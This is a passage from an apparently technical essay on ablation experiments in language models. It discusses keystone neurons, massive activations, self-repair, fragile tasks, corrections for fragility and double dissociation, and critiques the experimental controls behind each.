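| Zero random neurons | 90 | 0.706 | 0.486 |
| Zero random neurons within one type of matrix | 90 | 0.702 to 0.718 | 0.450 to 0.498 |
| Zero the neurons with the largest weights | 90 | 0.676 | 0.295 |
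| Zero random neurons | 144,064 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the keystone neurons | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the keystone neurons to their average on one prompt | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing would score about 0.25 on MMLU, so a score of zero means the model no longer gives usable answers, though it may still predict text well. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the keystone neurons also reduced every benchmark score to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) That model may have lost the ability to write a whole answer, during which it has to continue from its own mistakes.

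Weight size explains more of the collapse than the number of neurons or the type of matrix does. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing the neurons with the largest weights lowered the MATH500 score from 0.748 to 0.108. The controls make the other two explanations unlikely.

None of the controls matches the keystone neurons' activity. Zeroing a neuron changes the model's internal state in proportion to the neuron's activation. Ji and colleagues selected the most active neurons, so zeroing them was also a larger perturbation, which could matter a great deal. If a keystone neuron is 40 times as active as a typical one, and the neurons' contributions are roughly perpendicular, zeroing 90 keystone neurons removes as much squared length from the internal state as zeroing 144,000 typical neurons, which is about the number of random neurons it took to bring all the scores to zero. A closer control would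 use neurons that are just as active, but on only one, two or three of the four prompts.

The search also favors the keystone set, because Ji and colleagues enlarged it until the model collapsed. The collapse is therefore expected, and the main finding is how few neurons are needed to cause it. Five different sets of prompts led to largely the same neurons, with average overlaps of 74% to 97% depending on the model, so the keystone neurons are a property of the model rather than the prompts.

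Fine-tuning provides evidence that does not depend on damaging the model. Training only the keystone neurons' weights raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 29.3% to 50.3%, compared with 45.0% when all weights were trained. The keystone neurons are clearly necessary, but their special role remains unproven. The experiment did not include a random set of neurons of the same size, so the advantage may come from training so few weights.

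### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied individual activations thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations they examined in a layer were this large. These always appeared in the same two coordinates of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest averaged about 2,557, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

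Setting these four values to zero in one layer made perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

The model therefore depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the current prompt. In Li and Janson's terms, almost all the damage from zeroing them comes from spoofing rather than deletion. Sun and colleagues conclude that the values act as constant biases, fixed numbers added to a computation whatever the input. Later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens that hold these values.

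Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect, but this is a weak control because it changes each value by only about 0.2. Setting activations to their averages is a more informative test. The largest activation has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, so setting it to its average typically changes it by hundreds of times the median activation, yet this does no harm. The model still works after large changes to this value and fails only when it is set to zero.

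Setting the keystone neurons to average values did not prevent the damage, which Ji and colleagues take as evidence that the neurons' exact values at each token matter. But they used a single value from one prompt throughout the answer, whereas Sun and colleagues set each activation to its average for that kind of position. Setting the keystone neurons to averages for each position, taken over many prompts, would show whether they carry information about the prompt or only a fixed pattern.

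### Redundancy and self-repair

A component can also be important without being fragile. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of importance in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond, so it is the raw effect.

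In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also removes input to later layers. After ablation of an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that supplied 1 logit would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3.

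Their toy model shows how a raw effect of zero can have opposite meanings. Suppose a component supplies x, and the output is x plus the response of a later component. If the later component always responds with −x, the output is zero with or without the first component, so the first component makes no net contribution. If the later component stays silent until x is removed and then supplies the same amount, ablation again leaves the output unchanged, even though the first component supplied all of it in the intact model.

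Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. It varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss, so that ablating a head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the normalization amplifies everything that remains:

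change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the change in the factor offsets more than half of the drop from removing the head, even if no other head or neuron responds.

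A suitable control can correct for this. If removing a control vector shortened the stream by the same amount but had no direct effect on the correct token, it would raise that token's logit by 0.30. Subtracting this from −0.21 gives −0.51, close to what the head supplied. The subtraction must keep the signs, because in absolute terms the head's effect of 0.21 is smaller than the control's 0.30.

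Controls cannot reveal a backup that is inactive until the main component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such backups by measuring how much a head's effect grows after the main heads are ablated. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for the indirect-object task. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone separated these eight from the other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by the growth in effect scored 0.94.

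Some compensation is opposition already present in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues found this in true-or-false judgments and in the indirect-object task, where it appeared in all seven heads that followed their linear dose rule. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that consecutive layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their contributions. The later layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output, so removing the earlier layer also removes some of the opposition. This pattern cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 does not show it.

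Both processes can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten Pythia-410M heads that retrieve earlier text, one after another. The backup response grew with each removal, while the heads that normally suppress copied words became almost inactive. Once that suppression is gone, reducing it can no longer offset further losses, so a head's measured effect may depend on how many others the researcher has already removed.

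### Fragile tasks

Some tasks fail under almost any damage to a model. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two small models that combine standard attention with a sequence-processing mechanism that needs less computation. Removing either mechanism throughout the network lowered GSM8K accuracy from 35% to zero in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and from 40% to 3% or zero in Falcon-H1-0.5B, depending on which was removed. Borobia and colleagues call mathematical reasoning the most fragile ability they tested.

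A long solution can fail at many points. If a damaged model gets each of 100 necessary tokens right 99% of the time, it completes only 37% of solutions but still gets 99% of one-token answers right. However, these ablations do not prove that math is more fragile, because MMLU accuracy also fell to between 21% and 25%, about the level of guessing. Both abilities had disappeared, but guessing earns points only on multiple-choice questions.

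A milder ablation gives better evidence. Removing the mechanism that uses less compute from the last third of Falcon's layers lowered GSM8K accuracy from 40% to 16% but MMLU accuracy only from 56.8% to 53.8%. The GSM8K result comes from 50 questions, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Removing the 18 Qwen layers whose mechanism needs less compute left an average accuracy of 20.2% across five benchmarks, and removing 18 random layers left 19.9%, so accuracy can't be used to tell which group matters more. Perplexity still differs between groups, but the comparison depends heavily on which layers the random sets include. Removing the six attention layers raised perplexity to 625, while removing five random sets of six layers gave an average of 41,154. One of those sets included the first layer and reached 204,370, and the other four averaged 350. The attention layers therefore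 look much less important than random layers if the random sets include the first layer, and somewhat more important if they don't.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged a model that names pictures and compared its errors with those of 278 people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They added random noise to the weights of 10% to 100% of the units in one layer at a time. For each of 50 random draws, they searched 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level for the best match to each person. On average, 252.8 of the 278 people had a close match, with a standard deviation of 2.6 between draws. They conclude that the results hardly depend on which units receive the noise.

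This stability applies to the search, which can choose a different combination for each draw. With the combination fixed, 97.8% of people had a close match on the best draw but only 55.8% on the median draw, so the particular units and noise values still mattered. The results depended more on the draw when Yang and colleagues set weights to zero than when they used noise. In an earlier comparison with 81 people, the number of close matches ranged across draws from 48 to 81 with zeroing and from 74 to 81 with noise.

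Naming accuracy depended heavily on which layer received the noise, averaging 20.2% for the first layer and 71.9% for the last. A unit in the first layer could therefore seem important simply because almost any damage to that layer is harmful.

### Live decision points

The corrections for fragility have an apparent cost, which one can set out as an argument:

1. At some moments the outcome of a run is still open, while at others it is practically settled.
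2. Events at the open moments decide the outcome, so these moments matter most.
3. While the outcome is open, control perturbations can change it too, so fragility is high.
4. Dividing by fragility lowers scores at open moments relative to settled ones.
5. The correction therefore hides the moments at which outcomes are decided.

Suppose a sentence raises the probability of a model's final answer from 50% to 90%, and other sentences at that point would shift it by 20 percentage points on average. Near the end, another sentence shifts the probability by 1 point, and alternatives there would shift it by 0.1 points on average. Dividing each sentence's shift by the average shift from its alternatives gives 2 and 10, so the trivial later sentence ranks first. Subtracting the average instead gives 20 and 0.9 points, which sensibly puts the earlier sentence first. The objection that correcting for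 fragility can hide important sentences is strongest against the rule in *Prune to Probe*, which discards fragile moments altogether.

The argument is sound if someone uses the ratio to decide which moments matter. It does not show that the ratio hides important components within a moment when the outcome is open, because the ratio divides every component's effect at that moment by the same fragility. A component with seven times the effect of a typical control still stands out, however open the outcome is.

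The converse of the third premise is also false, because a fragile moment is not always an open one. A perturbation can turn the output into nonsense even when no decision was pending. Researchers can find open moments by sampling many continuations from the same point in the unperturbed model and checking whether the answers differ, as studies of reasoning steps already do.

The main reply is that the raw effect and the ratio measure different things. Suppose a candidate wins an election by one vote. Any of the winner's supporters could have reversed the result by voting for the other side, so the raw effect of each of their votes is a reversed result. Each vote also has a ratio of 1 when compared with the other supporters' votes. Both numbers are right, because each vote was decisive but no more so than the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between the quantity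 measured and the claim made as a separate kind of error, and overcorrection is an example.

Multiplying the ratio by fragility recovers the raw effect, so a researcher loses information only by reporting the ratio alone.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have long faced the problem of fragile tasks. A patient who fails test X but passes test Y may have lost an ability that only X requires, or X may be harder, so that any damage affects it first. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes the classic example. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but still understand language, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

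The opposite patterns rule out difficulty as the only explanation. Suppose both tests depend on a single capacity r, and having more of it never lowers either score. If patient 1 does worse than patient 2 on X, patient 1 must have less of the capacity:

r₁ < r₂, and therefore Y(r₁) ≤ Y(r₂)

If patient 1 nevertheless does better than patient 2 on Y, a single capacity cannot explain the results. The argument compares patients only within the same test, so it does not matter whether one test is harder or uses a different scale.

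Avoiding comparisons between different scales is an advantage. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated parts of language models to test whether the damage affects comprehension and production differently, using KL divergence to control for its overall severity. It had to withdraw two of its measures because one depended on the scales of the scores and the other was explained by a term that both scores shared.

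The logic assumes that more damage never helps, but ablations sometimes improve a network's predictions. Opposite patterns can also arise from chance, if a researcher searches through many ablations, or from scores near their minimum. In the Qwen experiment by Borobia and colleagues, removing attention hurt MMLU more, while removing the more efficient mechanism hurt a commonsense test more. But the MMLU scores were 21.4% and 25.0%, and guessing would score about 25%, so the difference is weak evidence about knowledge. Even a genuine double dissociation shows only that more than one capacity is involved, and those capacities may share most of their components.

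*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to select neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4% on average, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Ablating language neurons caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, while ablating neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The drop on tasks not used for selection makes it less likely that the neurons matter only for one task's format.

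*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-3B. Swapping values in one subspace always changed the color the model reported but never the conclusion it drew from that color, and swapping values in a second subspace did the reverse. In Falcon3, swaps in the first subspace also changed the conclusion in 49% of cases, and swaps in the second changed the reported color in 29%. Both subspaces came from distributed alignment search, which Liu and Chen showed can exploit pathways the model does not normally use. The result therefore shows that the outputs can be controlled separately, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally computes them separately.

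Other studies found less separation. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) removed single units from a network that repeats real and invented words, and found only a single dissociation. Removing one unit caused errors on up to 80% of both kinds of word, because the network stopped each word too early. That unit is necessary for both tasks, but removing it does not show whether they use different mechanisms.

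*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) selected units associated with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Removing them did more damage than removing the same number of random units, but in OLMo, a standard language model, the two kinds of damage were hard to distinguish. In OLMoE, which activates only some of its subnetworks for each token, removing the Wernicke units lowered an overall language score faster than removing the Broca units, which indicates more severe damage but not that the units support a separate ability.

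*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal reproduces each type of aphasia. Across 13 pairs, the Broca and Wernicke sets shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance, even after excluding heads whose removal alone had no effect. Some of the shared heads may serve both abilities, and others may be places where almost any damage impairs language.
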